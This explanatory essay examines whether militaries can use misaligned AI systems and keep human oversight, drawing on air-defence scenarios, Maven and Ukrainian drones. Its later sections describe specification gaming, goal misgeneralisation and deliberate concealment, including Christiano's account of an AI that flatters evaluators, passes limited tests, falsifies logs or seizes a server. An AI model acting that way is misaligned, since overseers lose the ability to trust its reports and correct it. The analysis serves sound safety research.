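# Can militaries use misaligned AI systems and keep human oversight?

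## What it means for a military AI to be useful, misaligned and overseen

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, recommend targets, guide weapons and schedule repairs. Many of these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers, so a system can be very capable and still not pursue quite what its commanders want. Could such a system be useful to a military? Would the people in charge be satisfied with the results, and would their satisfaction be good evidence that the system was doing what they wanted?

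Governments already make choices that depend on the answers. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the urgency appropriate and argues that alignment, meaning that a system pursues the objectives its operators intend, will matter more as systems improve.

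In a hypothetical case, a city under regular drone and missile attack hands its air defence to an AI system. The system merges the radar feeds, decides which objects are threats, assigns interceptors to them and, in the largest raids, fires without waiting for approval. Its commanders want few deaths on the ground, no airliner shot down, and enough interceptors left for the next night.

### Three basic terms

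*Military usefulness* is how much a system improves the chance, speed or cost of achieving a military aim, compared with forces that lack it. For example, an AI air-defense system is useful if fewer people die under it than under human crews with the same radars and interceptors, even if it makes mistakes every night. A system can therefore be useful without pursuing exactly the right objective.

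A system is *misaligned* when it pursues an objective other than the one its operators intend. Here, a system "pursues" an objective if its behaviour consistently tends to bring that objective about, whether or not the system has a mind. Misalignment can arise when training rewards a shortcut that the designers did not foresee (specification gaming), or when the system learns a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions (goal misgeneralisation).

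*Human oversight* is people's ability to understand what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. If a system lets a missile through at dawn and an officer works out why at noon, she can correct the system for the next raid, but she did not fully oversee it during the dawn attack.

### Misalignment and unreliability

A military system can fail without being misaligned. In 1991 a software timing error made a Patriot air-defence battery miss an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. This was a case of *unreliability*, which here means failure caused by a lack of skill or by a fault, not by a wrong objective.

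CNAS gives three reasons for treating misalignment separately. First, more capability fixes a system that isn't good enough, but it can make a misaligned system worse. Second, a misaligned system can pass its tests, because the wrong objective may produce correct-looking behaviour until conditions change. Third, its errors are more likely to compound, because they push in the same direction and the system may resist correction.

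Skill can make a misaligned system more harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raid of 20 missiles and 80 decoys meets 60 interceptors, and that each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying a decoy and a 50% chance of destroying a missile. A system that cannot tell missiles from decoys spreads its shots evenly, stopping about 6 missiles and letting 14 through. If engineers give it the ability to tell them apart and its objective is to stop missiles, it fires three interceptors at each missile, and only two or three missiles get through. If it has instead learned to maximise the number of interceptions, it fires everything at the decoys and all 20 missiles land. It then records about 54 interceptions, compared with 17 or 18 for the system that aims to stop missiles.

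The same example shows why CNAS writes only that capability "might" worsen outcomes. Against an enemy without decoys, the system that counts interceptions would defend the city well, and more skill would make it better. The harm begins when making more interceptions no longer protects the city better, so a test range without decoys would not reveal the problem.

In practice, the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. A single missed missile looks the same whether a fault or a wrong objective caused it, so an investigator needs to find a pattern across many cases. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) count "pure malfunctions" as a separate route to losing control of an AI system, and expect some to occur even if developers solved alignment.

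### Kinds of system, and where people stand

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator (US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09). The category is broad. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) includes both a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight when jamming cuts the link to its pilot, and the German firm Helsing's Centaur software, which flew a Gripen fighter in an air combat test while a human on board supervised.

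A *decision-support system* is software that ranks, recommends or plans while a person formally decides. The Israeli military uses one called Lavender. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender scores people by how likely they are inferred to be a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Wood and colleagues stress that objections to one type of system often do not apply to another. The worry about a guidance module is mostly whether it hits the right vehicle, whereas people using a system that nominates targets may also hand over the judgement of who is to die.

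The newest kind uses a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as an agent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how such an agent works. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, takes a plain-language goal and breaks it into steps. It uses tools such as databases, searches or sensors, checks the results, and repeats the cycle until it has met the goal. A commander could say that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage, and the agent would decide which cameras to consult and how much weight to give each. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management product of the US firm Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But the US promised agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its January 2026 strategy. The kill chain is the sequence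 of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The city's air defence could recommend engagements to an officer, fire by itself, or use a language model to rewrite the defence plan as the raid develops.

Oversight is an ability, and a person can lack it despite having a formal role in a system's decisions. Formally, a human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each action, *on the loop* if a person watches and can veto actions as they happen, and *out of the loop* if neither holds. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a future version of a ship's close-range gun that must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, but with 200 targets a second she has, in effect, no choice but to keep pressing. Slower systems can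 produce a milder form of the same problem through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

### What a satisfied commander may be reporting

Suppose that after six months the officer in charge of the city's air defence writes to her ministry that the system performs well and that she wants no changes. She could write this in at least three different situations.

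The outcomes may be good. Few people have died, no airliner has been shot down, and the stock of interceptors is not running low. Anyone who checked the hospital records would find the same low death toll.

Or the outcomes may look good on every measure she has. The system may have learned to intercept missiles over the villages outside the city, where falling debris kills people whom the command's damage reports do not cover. Interceptions would be high, deaths in the city low, and spending within budget. Her report would be honest, but she would be horrified to learn of the deaths in the villages.

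In a third version, the outcomes really are good, including for the villages, but nobody can change them any more. The crews who ran the defence by hand have moved to other posts. The supplier needs months to retrain the system, and no one dares to switch it off while there are raids every night. The commander is satisfied, and given the facts that week, she is right to be. The next week a ceasefire begins, and the government wants relief flights to enter along the corridor the attackers used. The system still treats anything that comes that way as hostile.

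The two cases need different checks. Counting the casualties that the command's own reports miss would reveal the deaths in the villages. Even a complete count would not show that people had lost the power to correct the system, which they can discover only by trying to change what it does or by practising running the defence without it. Satisfaction with the system is weak evidence in both cases, and collecting more of it does not help.

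### Control and loss of control

Most writing on the subject asks whether humans keep "control", a word with several meanings. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes Australian military doctrine as its model. In that doctrine, control is an authority that a commander holds over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Command is wider and includes responsibility, accountability and leadership. The commander of the city's defences has control in this sense because she was appointed to her post, whatever the machine does.

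*Meaningful human control*, a term from the international debate on autonomous weapons, requires more. Hepworth and colleagues define it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. They report four elements that recur in earlier definitions: operators with enough training and information to decide well, a way to intervene and enough time to do so, a design that testing has shown to be predictable and reliable, and a framework of accountability from design to retirement.

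Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want and leave the machine for later. Control, for them, is the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set their goals and to re-set them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
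- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan, which cyberneticists call requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

This account distinguishes the two flawed versions of the city. In the version where debris falls on the villages, the system's goal no longer matches the commander's, and her sensing does not pick up the difference. In the version where the relief flights cannot come in, the sensing works and the system is meeting its old goal, but no one can re-set that goal. Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone at a particular level. The battery's crew may have lost control while the ministry has kept some, because it can still withdraw the whole system and accept the losses.

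Definitions of *loss of control* vary even more. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out two official ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, is much broader in one respect, because it includes any system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended. These definitions classify the two flawed versions of the city differently.

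| Definition | Debris falls on the villages | Nobody can change the system's goal |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful: staff can still modify the system or shut it down, but hardly direct it reliably | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No: the command can take over once it finds out | Only if there is no clear way to rebuild the means of control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Not before the ceasefire; arguably afterwards |
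| Chin and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

The two official definitions of loss of control concern general-purpose AI, so they would apply to the city's defences only if a frontier model ran them. Misalignment is already a loss of control under the Senate bill's definition, but under the International AI Safety Report's, a military could use a misaligned system for years without losing control of it. This difference alone may explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether misaligned systems are safe to use.

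Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity in loss of control. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An air-defence failure could plausibly be a deviation or a bounded loss of control. It could also be accidental. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones. Its accidental cases include dependence so deep that people can no longer agree to switch a system off, and systems that interact faster than people can supervise.

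### Two claims to test

Hepworth and colleagues argue that militaries can add useful capability and keep oversight through what they call meaningful human command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a superior states the purpose, the limits and the desired end state, and subordinates choose how to get there. A machine could receive the same kind of delegation. It would act quickly, and keep acting when jamming cuts its communications link, but a human commander would still set its purpose and limits.

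Delegation of this kind presupposes a subordinate who pursues the commander's intent, which a misaligned system fails to do. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reproduce an earlier assessment of mission command's principles, which finds that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that intent, shared understanding and initiative apply only partly. They also accept that a machine is more likely to misread or exceed its orders in complex settings.

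The opposing view is that the most valuable uses are valuable because they dispense with oversight. Davidovic argues this about language-model agents that merge battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake. Militaries want these agents because they take initiative, interpret messy information, set their own sub-goals and remember earlier tasks. Each of those features also moves a decision away from people. An agent that decides whether the evidence suffices also decides when to consult a human, and an agent that turns "maintain air superiority" into a changing list of sub-goals is reinterpreting its commander's intent. Davidovic requires, at minimum, that human judgement be a key part of the explanation and the justification of what happened. She thinks these agents fail that standard. She also rejects the reply that people could monitor the agents, because any monitor fast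 enough would have to be an AI agent itself.

Simpson reaches a similar point by considering machines that advise commanders. If a machine's greatest advantage is in proposing plans that no human would have chosen, a commander cannot check those plans against her own judgement and can rely only on the machine's general record. Simpson expects responsibility to move from commanders to the institutions that approve the system, but he does not conclude that militaries should refuse such advice.

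Neither side has yet shown that its claim holds for fielded systems in general. Davidovic reasons from uses she expects militaries to adopt, Hepworth and colleagues from doctrine and an imagined operation, and Simpson largely from games and simulations. Simpson's argument also leaves open how much of AI's military value lies in surprising plans and how much in doing routine, checkable work faster. Researchers could test the competing claims by putting the human check back into a given task and measuring how much usefulness is lost. CNAS suggests a reason the result could change over time. Organisations now limit what their AI systems may see and do, and the systems would be more valuable with wider access and authority if people had grounds for confidence in their alignment. If oversight supplies those grounds, removing it to gain speed would also remove the reason for trusting the systems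 with more access and authority.

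## Where military usefulness comes from and when it leaves no time for people

How much a human check reduces an AI system's military usefulness depends on what makes the system useful. It may react faster than a person can, or keep working after jamming has cut its communications. It may let a few people direct many machines or handle many targets. It may produce plans and analyses that a human staff could not reproduce. Many systems offer several of these advantages.

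### Speed of reaction

In an air-defence battery without automation, operators watch the radar picture, judge whether an object is hostile, choose a launcher and fire. In the largest raids, the system that defends the hypothetical city does all of this by itself. We can calculate whether it would still be fast enough if an officer had to approve each shot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile flies towards the city at 800 metres per second. The radar detects it 20 kilometres away, and an interceptor must meet it at least 5 kilometres away. The missile takes 18.75 seconds to cover the 15 kilometres between those points. Tracking it takes 6 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 5, which leaves 7.75 seconds for a person to look at the track, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve the shot. If six missiles arrive together, one officer has about 1.3 seconds for each.

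Other attacks leave more time or less. The table keeps the same 11 seconds for tracking and interceptor flight.

| Hypothetical attack | Time left for a person | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missile at 800 m/s, detection at 20 km | 7.75 s | 7.75 s |
| 6 missiles at 800 m/s, detection at 20 km | 7.75 s | 1.3 s |
| 6 missiles at 800 m/s, detection at 30 km | 20.25 s | 3.4 s |
| 6 drones at 50 m/s, detection at 20 km | 289 s | 48 s |
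| 100 drones at 50 m/s, detection at 20 km | 289 s | 2.9 s |

An officer has time to examine each slow drone if there are only a few, but not if there are a hundred. A longer-range radar helps against the missiles because each extra kilometre adds 1.25 seconds of warning. Removing the need for an officer's approval does not always help. A missile at twice the speed would cross the 15 kilometres in about 9.4 seconds, which is too little time to track and intercept it even without waiting for approval.

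The officer could also decide before the raid. No airliner flies at 800 metres per second, so she could authorise the system to fire at anything that approaches at that speed from a given direction. This would barely slow the defence, and she would still determine what it may attack. But she would lose the chance to notice during the raid that her rule also covers something she had not considered, such as a friendly missile crossing the same sector.

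Some interceptors steer themselves at high speed but leave the slower choice of what to attack to a person, who approves each target. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a drone that locks on to a target at up to 2 kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses an "Intercept" button, and the drone then flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still control its thrust or detonate it remotely.

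### Operation under jamming

The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it into the target using video from its camera. Jamming breaks the radio link that carries the video and the pilot's commands. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the rest of the way. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, describes a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres.

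Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video of one flight. The drone lost its signal several times early on. At 56 seconds the pilot's screen showed that the drone was waiting for confirmation of a target, and by 62 seconds it had locked on.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Destroying a target can then take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, so units without expert pilots can benefit too.

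These figures are much less reliable than they look. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers. A strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The manual hit rate is also disputed. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the rate had fallen to 30–50%. Compared with that rate, automated guidance would multiply success by 1.4 to 2.7. CSIS's own ranges imply a multiple of 3.5 to 8, although CSIS summarises it as three to four.

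Other evidence is weaker. The first ten test launches of the TFL-1 all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, but a module that hits 75% of the time would do the same in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. A soldier in those trials said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Forbes, which Euromaidan Press cites, treated the 80% hit rate as a claim and considered human pilots superior. The evidence supports a real advantage under heavy jamming, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, and there is little evidence on how the drones compare with a skilled pilot who has a clear signal.

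Armed forces have kept buying AI-enhanced drones. In 2024 Ukraine began purchasing 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to the publication Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely to short-range FPV drones from 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

Militaries keep most of the gain if a person must choose each target, because the pilot can choose it before the link fails. CSIS found that people still made engagement decisions in Ukraine. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard likewise describes "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and guidance, rather than independent weapons. The gain would disappear if a person had to keep approving the attack until impact, because that would require the link that the enemy has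 jammed.

But after lock-on, the pilot may be unable to call the drone off. At an assumed 20 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 25 seconds, during which a civilian could walk up to the target vehicle. CSIS reports that target recognition now works at 1 kilometre on average in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At the same speed, a drone that locks on from 2 kilometres away would fly for 100 seconds during which the pilot might not be able to recall it. A longer lock-on range makes the drone more useful against jamming but also lengthens the time in which nobody can correct it.

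Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which can be many kilometres long and can't be jammed, so the pilot stays in control to the end. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts their share at 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's, without giving a source. If those figures are roughly right, both armies have found a way to keep much of the military usefulness of autonomy without handing over any decision.

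People who travel with a machine can still oversee it after it loses communications. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to speed up the adoption of frontier models for warfighters and intelligence analysts. Suppose a navy installs such a model on a warship's own computers to summarise sensor reports and suggest repairs or routes after the satellite link has gone. The crew can still read and reject each suggestion, so jamming alone is no reason to let the model act without them. But if the model starts to make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, its developers cannot see them or send a correction until the link returns.

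### Many machines per person

A force of hand-flown drones needs one pilot for every drone in the air. Autonomy removes that requirement. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026 by the US research organisation RAND, treats quantity against quality as one of four contests that AI may change, along with hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. RAND offers these as a framework and a preliminary assessment, because researchers are only beginning to understand how AI changes fighting.

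One of RAND's examples, as ScienceBlog retells it, sets a swarm of 950 cheap drones against a smaller number of better ones. The swarm wins "every time" under a mathematical model from the First World War. The description fits the square law of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side loses machines in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

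A and B are the numbers of machines on the two sides, and a and b are the rates at which one machine on each side destroys enemies. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is the effectiveness of each machine times the square of their number, and the stronger side wins. If the 950 cheap drones face 100 expensive ones (an invented figure), the swarm wins only if each expensive drone is less than about 90 times as effective as a cheap one. The model also assumes that every machine can shoot at every enemy and that no weapon destroys many drones at once.

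A swarm can keep much of this advantage even if a person approves each attack. Suppose each approval takes 10 seconds and the 950 drones find their targets over five minutes. Then 32 officers could approve every attack, whereas flying the drones by hand would take 950 pilots. If the drones find their targets within 30 seconds, the force needs 317 officers, so the saving in people depends largely on the swarm attacking slowly enough for the officers to keep up.

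### Many targets per person

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, which the data company Palantir builds. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems for drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven programme, recalled that collecting data took 97% of the time and analysing it took 3%, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

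Maven combines data from these sources on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone pictures, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target by distance, fuel and time to arrive. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

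Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller cell did this in exercises, where no real enemy was attacking its networks or hiding from its sensors. Probasco relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had built or used the targeting system, and she left out the details of its use because it was still in operation. At least 21 companies supplied software, so some of the labour may have moved from the cell to contractors.

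Army leaders also hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. Probasco reports no exercise that reached this goal. At that rate, twenty people sharing this work and doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds.

Soldiers in the targeting cell also noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. If the cell had removed those soldiers to save time, it might have kept using the weaker version.

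### The pace of strikes in the Iran war

The United States used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by the end of the first week. CSIS estimated that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day.

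It is unclear how much of this pace came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two statements could both be true if they count different things, but if the military managed half the scale without Maven, it is not obvious that Maven produced a tenfold increase. Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey's comparison of US forces, which carried out about 2,000 strikes in Iran in four days, with the coalition against Islamic State, which took six months to reach that number.

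The wars also involved very different targets. Islamic State was an armed group that moved among civilians, while Iran had bases and launch sites that planners could list before the first day. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits the pace of strikes, and software cannot increase that number. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Maven probably sped up the handling of targets, but the strike counts do not show by how much.

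Central Command says that its AI tools do the first screening of incoming data and that people verify the results. The pace does not rule this out. If a proper review took one person 30 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 targets a day would require 500 hours of review, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, far more than a cell of 20 but far fewer than one of 2,000. A military could therefore keep most of the gain in scale and still staff careful review, but the number of targets does not show whether it did. That question became urgent after Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported on the strike in Minab.

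A high number of strikes is also not the same as military usefulness. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Faster targeting does not automatically spare civilians either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

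### Plans and analyses that a staff could not reproduce

Some analysis was never practical for people to do. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. AI systems now search this kind of material for vehicles, people and launchers.

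Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite images, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action. An anonymous official from the same agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS takes both accounts from Katrina Manson's book on Maven and gives no measurements to support the speed estimates. In the Iran war, AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

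A commander may have hours to approve a plan, so time is rarely the obstacle here. She needs to be able to check the plan without repeating the work, and often she can. Finding a missile launcher in a day's images might take an analyst years, but once a system has marked one, the analyst can confirm it in minutes. If a model infers from three months of detections that a warehouse supplies the launchers, it can list the lorries and dates behind that inference, and an analyst can look them up.

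Other results are harder to check. If a system reports that a valley contains no launchers, an analyst would have to search the whole valley to be sure. If it recommends a plan because the enemy will probably react in a certain way, the evidence for the plan is a forecast. The commander then faces the problem Simpson raised, of advice she cannot check herself. If she had to understand every step, she would have to reject the plans her staff could not have produced, and would lose the advantage those plans offer.

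It is uncertain how common such plans are in practice. Palantir demonstrated a language model in this role in 2023, using a hypothetical scenario in which an analyst asked about battlefield conditions and received several courses of action. Military staffs already choose among a few readable options like these. The published accounts of Maven contain no clear example of advice its users would not have considered themselves.

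### Uses where oversight costs little

In many tasks, a human check takes a negligible share of the total time. If spare parts take two weeks to arrive, a ten-minute review of the order lengthens the process by 0.05%. A mistaken order wastes money, but the depot can usually send the part back. In maintenance, when a system predicts that a part will fail, an engineer can inspect it before she replaces it. Foreign Policy expects militaries to use AI agents in both areas within a few years, and also in offensive cyber operations, where a wrong step can be much harder to undo.

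When AI translates intelligence and does the first sorting, a linguist can likewise reread the few intercepted messages that will influence a decision and leave the rest to the machine. Ukraine uses a text-analysis tool called Griselda to draw intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications, and CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human labour in sound and text analysis. Maven also has a language-model tool that helps staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. An official can compare its answer with the written policy before releasing a document.

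When an AI system does the first sorting, analysts see only what it flags, so checking its results does not reveal what it wrongly discarded. If nobody would otherwise have read the material, even an imperfect sorter is an improvement. But if the system replaces analysts who used to read everything, the unit needs to keep some of them to read samples of the rejected material. This reduces the saving but adds no delay in an emergency.

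### What practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners where they saw the benefits and dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents (87%) had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

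Among the most significant opportunities for the military, 73% of respondents named cyber defence and 61% named intelligence analysis. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity. The top-ranked risk, which 62% placed among their three greatest concerns, was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can control. In a separate question, 59% named speed of response as a major gap in US defences against AI threats. Many of the same people therefore want the country to respond faster and fear that its commanders will lose control if it does.

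The survey records opinions and does not measure usefulness. Respondents came from professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, so people already concerned with AI risk may be over-represented. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute supported the project and has published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The questionnaire listed the answers in a fixed order, which can favour some of them.

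Respondents wanted people to keep making some decisions, however much speed that lost. Nearly all (96%) said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. A smaller majority, 56%, supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Asked which kind of AI the country should develop first, 28% chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose.

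Of the two leading opportunities, intelligence analysis mostly leaves time for a human check, but cyber defence often does not, because automated attacks can move faster than a person can approve each response. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section, 48% said that regaining control of a cyber agent that had exceeded its limits would depend entirely on how its developers and operators had set it up. No respondent was highly confident that operators could regain control.

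## How a misaligned system can leave its commanders satisfied

Operators who want to regain control of a system must first notice that something is wrong. A misaligned system may give them no sign of it. Its training may have rewarded whatever looked like success, its goal may have produced the intended behavior in every situation so far, or it may choose actions that hide its failures.

### A robot arm that only appeared to grasp

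Engineers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, an observable measure that stands in for those goals. The system can then take unintended shortcuts, which is called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare this to a student copying someone else's homework to earn a good mark.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. An algorithm inferred a reward that explained the person's choices, and the robot practised to earn as much of that reward as possible. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

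In another task, the robot had to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on video to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Training reinforced movements that happened to look like grasping, because those movements earned the evaluators' approval. The robot did not need any concept of a camera or an evaluator. The evaluators were sincerely satisfied, and this caused the failure because the training method had made their satisfaction the robot's objective.

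If engineers train the hypothetical city's air defence on the command's damage reports, those reports serve the same role as the camera. They don't cover the villages outside the city, so training can favour interceptions above those villages even if nobody intends to deceive the commander.

### The agent that learned to go right

Even if the training reward measures exactly what the designers want, a system can learn a different goal that earns the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally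 ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues use R for the objective the trainers intend and R′ for the objective the agent's behaviour appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new conditions still acts capably but appears to optimise R′ and earns little reward under R. An agent that fell into pits in the new levels would instead be showing a failure of capability. The researchers expect agents to learn R′ if it goes together with R in training and is either easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback.

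A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, but someone who saw only its success rate might conclude that it was looking for the coin and wasn't very good at finding it.

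Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result in this game by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the trainers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

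In each game, the trainers knew which two things to separate. A military may not know that every hostile missile in its exercises came from the east and that no relief flight did. A system trained in those exercises may stop everything that comes from the east. That would satisfy its commander until a ceasefire, when relief flights might come from the east too.

A system can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. A supply system trained during a shortage could likewise keep stockpiling interceptors that the launchers need, while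 its inventory reports look excellent.

### Deliberate concealment

In *deliberate concealment*, a system compares possible actions partly by what it predicts its overseers will see afterwards, and chooses one because it will give them a false picture. Neither the robot arm nor the coin agent had to predict what people would find out. Deliberate concealment does not require a mind, just as "pursuing" an objective does not.

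The difference matters when people add a check. A second camera would probably have exposed the robot arm, but a system that conceals its failures would account for the second camera and fail only outside both cameras' view.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes ways a misaligned system could satisfy its evaluators. It might flatter them, write code that passes the few tests they are likely to run, or falsify the logs they will read later. It might also take over the server, so that anyone who investigates remotely finds nothing wrong. More thorough evaluation makes the simpler tricks useless, but the system can still be rewarded for the more elaborate ones.

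### Christiano's story of a defence that always looks good

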